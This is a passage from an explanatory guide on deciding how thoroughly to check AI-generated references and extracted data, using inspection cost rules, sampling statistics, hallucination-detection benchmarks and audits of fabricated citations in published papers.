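These rates aren't directly comparable, mostly because of the unit used to count errors. Measured per field, references found by search have an error rate close to Elicit's. But extraction can look far worse than either if a paper counts as wrong when any of its values is wrong. If 10% of values are wrong and the errors are independent, only 12% of papers with 20 values each will have no errors.

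The studies also count different failures. A checker can count omissions from extracted data because the extraction table has a cell for every value it should contain. A reference list has no fixed set of entries, and none of the reference studies in the table counts relevant papers that the model failed to cite. The models, subjects and difficulty of the tasks also differ, and only Gartlehner and colleagues had a person correct the output before measuring the errors.

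In the running example, the 1,780 values that come with a genuine passage could still include extraction errors. If 6% of them are wrong, as in the climate study, there are about 100 errors. At 13%, the lower of Elicit's error rates, there are more than 230. A current model may do much better, but even a 1% error rate would leave about 18 wrong values.

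## Choosing between a full check and a sample

Checking all 1,780 quoted values to find the 18 wrong ones would take almost 15 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do. Factories face the same choice whenever they receive a delivery of parts, and their rule works fairly well for references and extracted values.

### The cost rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers, set out the rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Suppose it costs *c* to check one item, a missed error costs *L*, and the item error rate is *p*. An unchecked item then costs *pL* on average, so a check pays for itself when *pL* is more than *c*, or

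*p* > *c*/*L*

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of the book's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and would have paid $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even error rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Leaving them untested would have cost less than half a cent per circuit, so the company was wasting almost $18 on every 60-circuit television. In the other example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so it made sense to check every transaction.

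For references and extracted values, the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error are easier to measure in minutes. Confirming that a work exists and that its title, authors and year are right takes perhaps two minutes, and comparing an extracted value with its source takes about 30 seconds. The table shows how much time a missed error must waste before the check is worth making.

| Item error rate | Two-minute check | 30-second check |
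|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 1% | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 6.57% | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |

The 6.57% is the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1's court citations, and serves here only as an example.

Checkers also miss some errors. If they catch 80%, the losses in the table should be divided by 0.8, so a two-minute check at a 1% error rate is worthwhile only if a missed error would lose more than 250 minutes. Correcting an error takes time too. Deming could ignore the cost of a replacement part because the factory would have to replace a bad part sooner or later. But an author may never hear about a bad reference, so the time spent finding a better one should be subtracted from *L*.

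The price of a lookup can matter more than the time it takes. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases charge up to $100 per query. At that price and an error rate of 6.57%, a lookup is worth paying for only if a missed error would cost more than about $1,500. Canadians can search a free national database instead.

The hardest number to estimate is *L*. Deming assumed that the factory would test the finished product, so a bad part led to a repair bill. Nobody tests a literature review like this before it reaches readers. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's logic but points out that most of the loss from a bad part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. But a rough guess is often enough. At an error rate of 6.57%, the checker only has to decide whether the loss from a bad reference is more than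 half an hour.

When every item has the same error rate, check time and loss, the rule leads to checking everything or nothing, because every check is equally worthwhile. One traditional reason for sampling, that testing destroys the item, doesn't apply to references or extracted data. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War, where testing all of them would have left none to ship.

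### Why ten references out of 40 are not enough

Suppose a model wrote all 40 references with an error rate of 6.57%. The list will contain 2.6 bad references on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9343⁴⁰, or 93%.

| References checked | Bad references left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 87% |
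| 20 | 1.3 | 74% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

Checking ten references at random leaves about two bad ones in the list. About half the time, all ten will be correct, which may reassure the checker, but the other 30 still have an 87% chance of including a bad one.

A partial check achieves especially little for the effort if one bad reference brings the whole penalty. The first ten checks reduce the risk by only six percentage points, while the last ten reduce it by 49, so someone who has checked 30 references has more reason to continue than they had to start. This assumes that an editor or a program will go through the whole list. If the author will be caught only when a reader happens to look up a bad reference, each bad reference adds about the same small risk, and the simple cost rule applies again.

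### What 300 correct values prove

Suppose the checker draws 300 of the 2,000 extracted values at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a simple way to calculate how high it could be, which they called the *rule of three*. If none of *n* independent items is wrong, the error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

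Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains where the three comes from. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had suffered a disastrous blood-vessel injury. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

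For 300 values the limit is 1%, or about 20 wrong values in a table of 2,000. This falls to 18 if the calculation allows for the sample being 15% of the table. All 18 would be among the 1,700 unchecked values.

The limit describes a bad case, so using it as the best estimate is a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known about the rate. They discuss a new dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and with a prior based on that figure, they estimate the new dye's risk at 0.022%.

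One version of their method treats earlier knowledge as if it were an earlier sample. If that sample had *a* errors in *m* items, and the new one has *r* errors in *n*, the estimated error rate is

(*a* + *r*)/(*m* + *n*)

Someone with no idea of the error rate might start with one imaginary error in two items, which treats every rate as equally likely. If 300 values are then checked and all are correct, the estimated rate is 1/302, or 0.33%, and about six of the remaining 1,700 values are probably wrong. Another standard starting point, half an error in one item, gives 0.17% and about three wrong values. Winkler and colleagues warn that the choice of starting point matters a great deal when a sample contains no errors.

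Past results are a better starting point and can raise the estimate. Suppose the same tool made six errors in 100 values on a similar table last month. The combined estimate is then 6/400, or 1.5%, which is above the rule-of-three limit.

The cost rule uses the average estimate of the error rate, not the upper limit. Suppose a wrong value wastes 100 minutes and a check takes 30 seconds, so the break-even error rate is 0.5%. A checker who uses the upper limit of 1% will spend 14 more hours on the other 1,700 values, while one who uses the average of 0.33% will stop. The upper limit is more appropriate for someone who has to assure others that the table is unlikely to be worse than a stated standard.

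### When a sample is informative about the rest

If each item has the same fixed chance *p* of being bad, independently of the others, then the number of bad items in a sample is independent of the number among the items left over. Alexander Mood published this surprising result in 1943, and Barnett (1991) derives it step by step in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*.

To see why, take a sample of *n* items from a total of *N*. The chance of finding *r* bad items in the sample and *s* in the remainder is

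[C(*n*, *r*) *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ] × [C(*N* − *n*, *s*) *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ]

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. Only the first bracket contains *r*, and only the second contains *s*, so learning *r* doesn't change the chances for *s*. Coin tosses work the same way: ten heads in a row from a fair coin reveal nothing about the next 30 tosses.

If the checker knows that the error rate is exactly 1%, the 1,700 unchecked values will contain 17 errors on average, whether the sample of 300 had no errors or ten. It would then make no sense to check a sample first to decide whether to check the rest. The sample still gives some information about the whole batch, because errors found in it count towards the batch's total. Barnett wrote to correct two authors who had concluded from this that it gives none.

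Samples are useful because checkers rarely know the error rate. Suppose an extraction is equally likely to have gone well, with 0.5% of values wrong, or badly, with 10% wrong. Checking a value takes 30 seconds and a missed error wastes 30 minutes, so the break-even error rate is 1.7%. The checker draws 30 values at random.

| Errors in the sample | Estimated error rate for the rest | Check the rest? |
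|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | No |
| 1 | 5.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 9.6% | Yes |

Checking all 2,000 values would take almost 17 hours. If none were checked, the missed errors would be as bad as losing more than 52 hours, on average. Taking the 15-minute sample first, and checking the rest only if it contains an error, brings the average loss to about 13.5 hours, counting both the checking time and the errors that slip through. That is more than three hours less than a full check.

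A sample is worth taking only if some possible result would change what the checker does next. By the rule of three, it takes about 3*L*/*c* correct items in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate *c*/*L*. For the extracted values, this is 3 × 30/0.5 = 180, which is feasible. Suppose a bad reference wastes a working week, or 2,400 minutes, and each reference takes two minutes to check. The checker would need 3,600 correct references in a row, but the list has only 40, so no sample can show that the rest are safe to leave unchecked. This is a better argument for checking every reference than any particular error rate.

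Sampling is also of little use when errors are extremely rare. Baudin considers a supplier that had three bad parts in its last million and now delivers 1,000 more. With no inspection, the chance that the factory receives no bad parts is 99.6%. Inspecting 260 of the parts raises it to 99.7%.

### When the errors are in a few papers

The rule of three assumes that items are independent, and clustered errors violate this assumption. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* compares independent items to throws of a die.

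Suppose all the errors are in five of the 100 papers. To save time opening files, the checker picks 15 papers at random and checks all 20 values in each, or 300 in total. The chance of missing all five bad papers is

(85/100) × (84/99) × (83/98) × (82/97) × (81/96) = 0.44

The checker finds no errors 44% of the time, then applies the rule of three to 300 values and concludes that at most 1% of the table is wrong. If half the values in the bad papers are wrong, the true figure is 2.5%. The 300 values come from only 15 independent papers, so the sample size is 15, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 18% of papers being bad.

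Taking three values from each of the 100 papers also gives a sample of 300, but it includes values from every bad paper. If half the values in each bad paper are wrong, the chance of finding no errors is about 1 in 77,000. If each bad paper has only one wrong value, spreading the sample has no advantage, because both methods miss all five errors about 44% of the time. Spreading the sample also takes longer, because the checker has to open 100 files instead of 15.

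Because errors cluster, any error is also worth following up. In this example, a checker who finds one wrong value from a paper can expect nine of the other 19 (47%) to be wrong too. That is far above the break-even rate, so all the values from that paper need checking, even if the rest of the table doesn't.

### What a missed error costs

A physicist who depends on arXiv could easily lose more than a working week to a year's suspension. Lawyers face a similar risk. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and judges have been increasing penalties because, in one court's words, "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges also lose time looking for cases that don't exist. An author who counts only their own losses will therefore check less than would be best for everyone.

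The harm from a wrong value depends largely on how people use it. Suppose the model enters 120 patients instead of 112 for one trial, and the review reports only the average size of its 100 trials. The average changes by 0.08 patients, which will mislead nobody.

A different error of the same kind could reverse the review's conclusion. Suppose the review combines five trials of 100 patients each. Patients improved by an average of 2 points in four of the trials and got worse by an average of 1 point in the fifth. The standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ, is 10 in every trial, so the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is 10/√100 = 1. A common way to combine trials is to weight each one by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. These five trials therefore count equally, and the combined result is an improvement of 1.4 points.

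Suppose the model puts the fifth trial's standard error, 1, in the column for standard deviations. The software divides it by √100 again, gets 0.1, and gives that trial 100 times the weight of each of the others. The combined result becomes (4 × 2 − 100 × 1)/104, or about −0.9, so a treatment that seemed to help now seems to do harm. Adding more trials doesn't fully solve the problem. If 99 trials had found the 2-point improvement, the same mistake would still cut the combined result from 1.97 to 0.49. Methods that allow for real differences between trials are usually less sensitive to this mistake.

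Searching the paper for the number wouldn't reveal the mistake, but comparing standard deviations across trials could, since a 1 among several 10s looks odd.

### Where the common rule reverses

Checking every reference but only a sample of extracted values is right when bad references are harmful and fairly common, and wrong values do little harm. Three situations call for a different approach.

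**The model reliably recalls famous works.** In the Thai law test, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory without inventing any. If those citations were independent, the rule of three would put its rate of invention below 0.05%, and a two-minute check would save time only if a miss wasted more than about 68 hours. But different cases often rely on the same sections, so the citations were probably not independent and the true limit is higher. There is much less evidence for research papers, and Niimi's citation thresholds are too uncertain to rely on.

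A safer reason to skip the full check is that an error would do little harm. If a colleague wants a list of classic papers to read, an invented paper might waste five minutes of their time. If each reference takes two minutes to check, checking them all saves time only if more than 40% are invented, so looking up a few is enough.

**A program can look everything up.** Suppose a program checks references in almost no time but wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, and a person spends two minutes on each flag. The person then spends an average of 0.2 minutes per correct reference instead of two. At a 1% error rate, the check is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about 20 minutes, compared with 200 when checking by hand. The program should check every reference, and the person can concentrate on the ones it flags. It can also search the papers for all 1,780 quoted passages to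 find invented quotations, so a person needs to sample the extracted values only for subtler mistakes.

The time saved depends on how complete the database is. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. When a database has gaps like these, a person may spend more time clearing correct references than finding bad ones.

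**If the review's conclusion depends on a single extracted number**, such as a dose or effect estimate, somebody has to check that number. A random sample of 300 from the 2,000 values has only a 15% chance of including it. A factory handbook from Western Electric, once the main maker of American telephone equipment, similarly lists full inspection as common practice for parts whose failure could injure someone, and for very small production runs, where setting up a sample may not be practical. A table of 60 values is also worth checking in full, since that takes half an hour.

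### A decision table

The table below applies the cost rule to the running example. The check times and losses are guesses that readers should replace with their own. Each loss should allow for the chance that nobody ever notices the error.

| Items | Minutes per check (*c*) | Minutes lost per miss (*L*) | Break-even rate (*c*/*L*) | Plausible error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 references from memory | 2 | 2,400 | 0.08% | 1–95% | Check all |
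| 11 references found by search | 2 | 2,400 | 0.08% | At least 0.5% for the wrong paper | Check all |
| 22 references copied from records | 0.5 | 2,400 | 0.02% | 0.1–5% for the wrong paper | Check title, authors and year of all |
| 10 values that decide the conclusion | 2 | 2,400 | 0.08% | 1–13% | Check all |
| 1 script that calculated 120 percentages | 15 | 3,600 | 0.4% | Unknown | Check it |
| 1,770 other quoted values | 0.5 | 30 | 1.7% | 1–13% | Sample first |

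If the whole plausible range is above the break-even rate, the checker should check every item. If the break-even rate falls inside the range, a sample can help settle the question. If the whole range is below the break-even rate, a full check isn't worth the time, but a small sample still is. SPC for Excel stresses that, even under Deming's rule, "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed.

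The script's potential loss is high because one mistake in it could make all 120 percentages wrong, at a loss of 30 minutes each. The numbers used to calculate those percentages need to be sampled along with the other values. The table leaves out the 100 values supplied from memory, which need to be extracted again.

The decision about the 1,770 ordinary values is the easiest to overturn. If doctors might look up any one of them to choose a dose, a missed error could waste 240 minutes or more. The break-even rate then falls to 0.2%, and every value needs checking. If the table is background for an internal meeting and a missed error wastes three minutes, the break-even rate is 17%, and it is enough to check a small sample for a general failure.

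Given the losses in the table, checking the 40 references, the ten decisive values and the script takes 82 minutes. Checking a sample of 180 ordinary values takes another 90, bringing the total to just under three hours. If the sample shows that the error rate is too high, checking the remaining 1,590 values brings the total to about 16 hours, all of the two working days available. Running the extraction again and checking a fresh sample from the new table may then be quicker.

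## Checking a reference list item by item

All 40 references in the running example need a full check, because one bad reference could waste far more time than it takes to look up every entry. The check has four steps, which go fastest in this order.

| Step | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the identifier: open the page that the DOI leads to | DOIs that don't exist or belong to another paper | Entries with no DOI, wrong details next to the right DOI |
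| Match the title, authors, year and venue against the publisher's page or a database | Fabricated references, metadata errors | Unsupported citations, mistakes in the record |
| Replace the entry with that record | Small errors that the eye skips, such as a missing co-author | A record for the wrong paper |
| Open the source and find the passage behind the claim | Unsupported citations, the wrong paper | Claims whose source the checker can't get hold of |

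### One invented entry, step by step

*Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a February 2027 conference, audits the references in research on computing education. One of the audited papers cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", on pages 36–42 of the proceedings of SIGCSE 2020, a computing education conference. No such study exists, though Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real person and one of the auditors. Suppose the review in the running example cites this entry for the claim that beginners make the same programming mistakes at every university.

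A missing DOI isn't suspicious in itself. In HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, only 46% of the genuine entries have one, and a program that only tested DOIs caught just 21.8% of the bad entries. An invented entry can also carry a real DOI. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* describes a bad reference to an article on thyroid nodules that has a valid DOI. The checker therefore has to read the page that the DOI opens. A dead link doesn't prove much either, because citation errors can come from people, tools or platforms (Jeremiah, 2026, *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*).

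Next, the checker searches for the title and finds nothing, but one failed search is not enough to call the entry fabricated. Xu and colleagues couldn't find "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" in Google Scholar or DBLP, a computer science database. After a long search they found a real paper by the same authors at the same conference, with a much longer title. It is better to look where the paper should be. The SIGCSE 2020 proceedings contain no article that starts on page 36. Together with the missing title, that is enough to call the entry fabricated. Research Information recommends checking a journal's page for the volume and issue in the same way, but warns about translations and journals that are hard to access.

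A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when an invented reference named a real researcher as its author, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than authors listed on comparable real references.

The paper that cites the invented study also cites a real paper, "Conversing with Copilot", but gives the wrong year and credits three people who didn't write it. Searching for the title alone wouldn't reveal these errors, so the checker has to compare every field. The most common author error that Denny and colleagues found was a missing name, sometimes from the middle of the list.

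Replacing the "Conversing with Copilot" entry with the database record corrects the year and all the names. In the tests of search-assisted references, this was also more reliable than having a model retype the details. The invented study has no record, so a search tool may return the closest match, perhaps a real study of beginners' mistakes. Accepting it would replace a fabricated reference with a real paper that the author has never read. A safe rule is to replace an entry only if its title and at least one author already match the record.

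The last step is to find the passage that supports the claim. Here there is no source to open, so the author has to find a real one or delete the sentence. If someone had accepted the closest match, only this step would reveal the error, because a study of students at one university can't show that beginners make the same mistakes everywhere.

### How well software finds bad entries

Kim and colleagues released HALLMARK in July 2026 and have since revised it. It contains 1,036 genuine entries, nearly all for papers from five leading machine-learning conferences, and 1,490 bad ones. The team made most of the bad entries by altering genuine ones or having a model invent them, and collected 108 from audits of published papers.

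The table below shows results for the largest part of the benchmark. The detection rate is the share of bad entries that a tool flags. The last two columns give the precision of those flags, calculated from the first two columns, for a list where half of the entries are bad and for one where 1% are.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are bad | Precision if 1% are bad |
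|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI test only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 85% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 56% | 1% |
| The team's own program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 96% | 21% |

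Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 checks 1,000 references. If 500 are bad, it flags 453 of them along with 77 good ones, so about 85% of its flags are right. If only ten are bad, it flags nine of them along with 152 good ones, and fewer than 6% of its flags are right. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second list has far fewer bad references to catch and more good ones to flag by mistake.

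The models in the table judged each entry from memory, except in the rows that mention lookups or the team's program. The benchmark probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because it uses well-known machine-learning papers from 2021–2023, which a model is likely to have memorised. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had presumably never seen. The two Claude models did about as well on these newer papers as on the older ones, but Kim and colleagues can't rule out that the Claude models had memorised the newer records too.

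With lookups, GPT-5.1 caught more bad entries but also wrongly flagged more good ones. It tended to label an entry fake as soon as one database lacked it, although no database is complete. The team recommends flagging an entry only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending unclear cases to a person. Their own program, bibtex-updater, works roughly this way. In the last row of the table, it classified the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude. That result probably overstates how well the program performs, because the team developed it alongside the benchmark.

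These rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the references. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10–37 percentage points. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% on the same entries.

Xu and colleagues got much worse results when they asked 13 models to judge 100 entries from their audit of published papers. Half of the entries were genuine. On average, the models recognised 15 of the 50 genuine entries and 23 of the 50 bad ones, for an accuracy of 38%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 genuine entries.

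The choice of entries may explain much of the gap between the two studies. If Xu and colleagues took their genuine entries from those their software failed to match, those entries were unusually hard to find. They also used older models. Still, someone whose reference list includes theses, reports and small journals should probably expect accuracy closer to theirs than to HALLMARK's.

A tool's ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work is real but some details are wrong. If flagging one of these counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater does better alone than with Claude's help. This matters a great deal to a conference that rejects papers over hallucinated references, but hardly at all to authors checking their own drafts, since they need to fix both kinds of error.

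If one reference in a list of 40 is bad, Claude Opus 4.7 will also flag about six good ones, which take only 12 minutes to clear. The more serious risk is a 9% chance that it misses the bad one. If 1% of references are bad to begin with, about 0.11% of those the model passes are still bad. In the running example, a two-minute check is worth the time once the chance of a bad reference reaches 0.08%, so the author should still look up every reference.

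Running the team's program and then Claude would lower the figure to about 0.01%, and the author could skip the entries that pass. But this relies on a result from a benchmark the team built alongside the program. Until someone reproduces that result independently, it is safer to use software only to decide which entries to look up first.

When a list has no fabricated references, every fabrication flag is wrong. Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers, and ran them through a checking service. The service flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven referred to real works but had faults such as a missing DOI or a title from an earlier version. In one case, the export had shortened "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen".

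### Whether the source supports the sentence

The last step requires opening the source, because a database can't settle it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from a real court filing. The filing cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, with the correct volume and page, and quotes the court as saying "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." Those words don't appear in the opinion, an error that every check except opening the source would miss.

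Lawyers usually cite a particular page, which makes it easier in law than in most fields to test whether a source supports a claim. Verma took about 2,750 citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to judge whether the citation supported the claim.

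| Model | Unrelated case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Good citations flagged (opinions / briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% / 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% / 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% / 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% / 50.8% |

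The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They missed wrong pages because they accepted a passage on the same topic as support. Telling them to verify the claim against the cited page raised detection by 7–36 points, but also produced more false alarms.

The wrong-page results may slightly understate the checkers' accuracy. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with the test's labels 84–88% of the time, so some pages labeled wrong may have supported the claim. If so, even a perfect checker would score below 100%.

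Verma's models were given the right text, but in LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the software had to find it. The team took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and added errors to half of them. They also included 300 AI-written descriptions of rulings. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 were wrong in one of five ways: the case didn't exist, its name and number didn't match, the page was wrong, the quotation was altered, or the ruling was misrepresented.

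With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, where the team had replaced only a word or two with synonyms, and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings. It did worst on wrong page numbers, catching 52.8%. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Some failures occurred because opinions and their page numbers weren't freely available, and paywalls cause the same problem for research papers.

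Scientists seldom cite a page, so the closest equivalent to a wrong page number is a paper on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. Search tools can easily produce this error. Tay describes a typical one, which labels the papers it retrieves R1, R2 and so on. The model writes an answer using those labels, and a script confirms that each label belongs to a retrieved paper. The script can stop the model from inventing papers, but not from overstating R1's findings or attributing R2's findings to R1.

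A model's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a paper supports a claim. As with extracted values, having the model quote the supporting passage is more useful, because a person can then find it and read it in context. If this takes ten minutes per paper, all 40 references take almost seven hours. In the running example, that fits into the two working days unless the sample of extracted values leads to a full check. If time is short, the references behind the review's main conclusions should come first.

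### What people miss

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they handle references and analysed 94 responses. Most respondents (91.5%) held authors mainly responsible for the accuracy of citations, yet 41.5% admitted copying entries in BibTeX, a common reference format, without checking them. Among those who used AI tools, 17.3% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 respondents who answered as peer reviewers, 76.7% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80.0% had never suspected a fake one. The team recruited respondents partly through social media, so the percentages are rough. The true figures could well be worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

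Even experts can miss invented citation details if they don't think to check them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to read a model's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The model often invented details such as DOIs, journal names and co-authors. When they read freely, only one scientist noticed, and only because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong.

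The scientists then reread the answers with a list of possible errors. According to the study's table, eight scientists found invented citation details this time, though the text mentions only five. Rereading alone may have helped. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly weak model, so the study provides little evidence of how often current models make such errors. But newer models' errors are probably no easier to notice, and a checklist takes almost no time to use.

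Even deliberate checking can fail. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked every citation, according to 林's (2026) Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The chatbot had still added a fake one. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor questioned it. "I was mortified," Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

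Neither account explains how the fake reference survived Topaz's check. The chatbot may have added it in a later round of editing. Authors can guard against this by checking the final file and by comparing the reference list before and after any AI edit, which makes unrequested new entries easy to spot.

Sometimes the supposed author is the first to notice a false reference. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He didn't recognise the publication, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

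### What reaches print

The episode with the chatbot led Topaz to audit the medical literature. The results appeared in *The Lancet* on May 7, 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The table compares this audit with two others.

| Audit | What it searched | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, *The Lancet* | 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Titles that four databases all lacked | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
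| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives, 2020 to August 2025 | The rise in unmatched titles since ChatGPT appeared | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Bad entries that people confirmed by hand | 739 references in 604 papers |

Topaz's team found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023. Retraction Watch reports that the share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers. CIDRAP reports that in one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

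Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found that most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. They measured the share of titles that their databases couldn't match before ChatGPT appeared, treated that as the normal level of errors and gaps, and attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. Their total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. The method estimates how common fabricated references are across a whole archive, but it doesn't identify individual fakes, so an author can't use it to check a draft.

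Both large audits covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but their results differ widely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues put the excess there at 0.27% of references. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. At about 39 references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, or one-twentieth of the other estimate.

The *Lancet* figure is probably too low. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. The team also estimated that 91% of its flags were right, but it didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the databases don't cover. The true rate may well lie between the two.

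Xu and colleagues found at least one bad reference in 1.07% of papers. The rate was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% for 2020–2024, so AI can't have caused all of the bad references. They also checked 400 references that their software had passed and found no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate among the passed references could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 missed bad references, compared with the 739 they confirmed.

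Quality control misses most fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The second estimate would be too high if some of the unmatched references were to real but obscure works, since authors had no reason to remove those.

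### Why screening a literature differs from checking a draft

The figure of one paper in 277 reflects only the fabricated references that remained after authors, reviewers and editors had a chance to remove them, and it includes papers whose authors never used AI. A fresh AI draft has had no such filtering. If its references came from memory, the error rates from the earlier tests, which run from about 1% to 95%, are a better guide to how much to check.

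This difference in error rates also changes what software can do. If Claude Opus 4.7 checked the *Lancet* audit's 97.1 million references with its false-positive rate of 15.4%, it would wrongly flag about 15 million. Judging by its 91% precision, the audit itself produced only about 360 false flags, or roughly four per million references. It kept that number low by accepting any reference found in even one database. An author should instead investigate anything odd, because a false alarm takes only a couple of minutes to clear.

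When bad references are rare, even a cautious program flags many references that aren't bad. Xu and colleagues' software flagged only 2,530 of 2.2 million references, about one in 870. A month of hand-checking showed that 51.4% of those flagged were valid, 19.4% were to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were bad.

Auditors also work from extracted text, which can introduce errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct but the ACM's database had a faulty copy. Another 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference. An author rarely faces this kind of confusion, because they have the original list and can usually remember why an entry is there.

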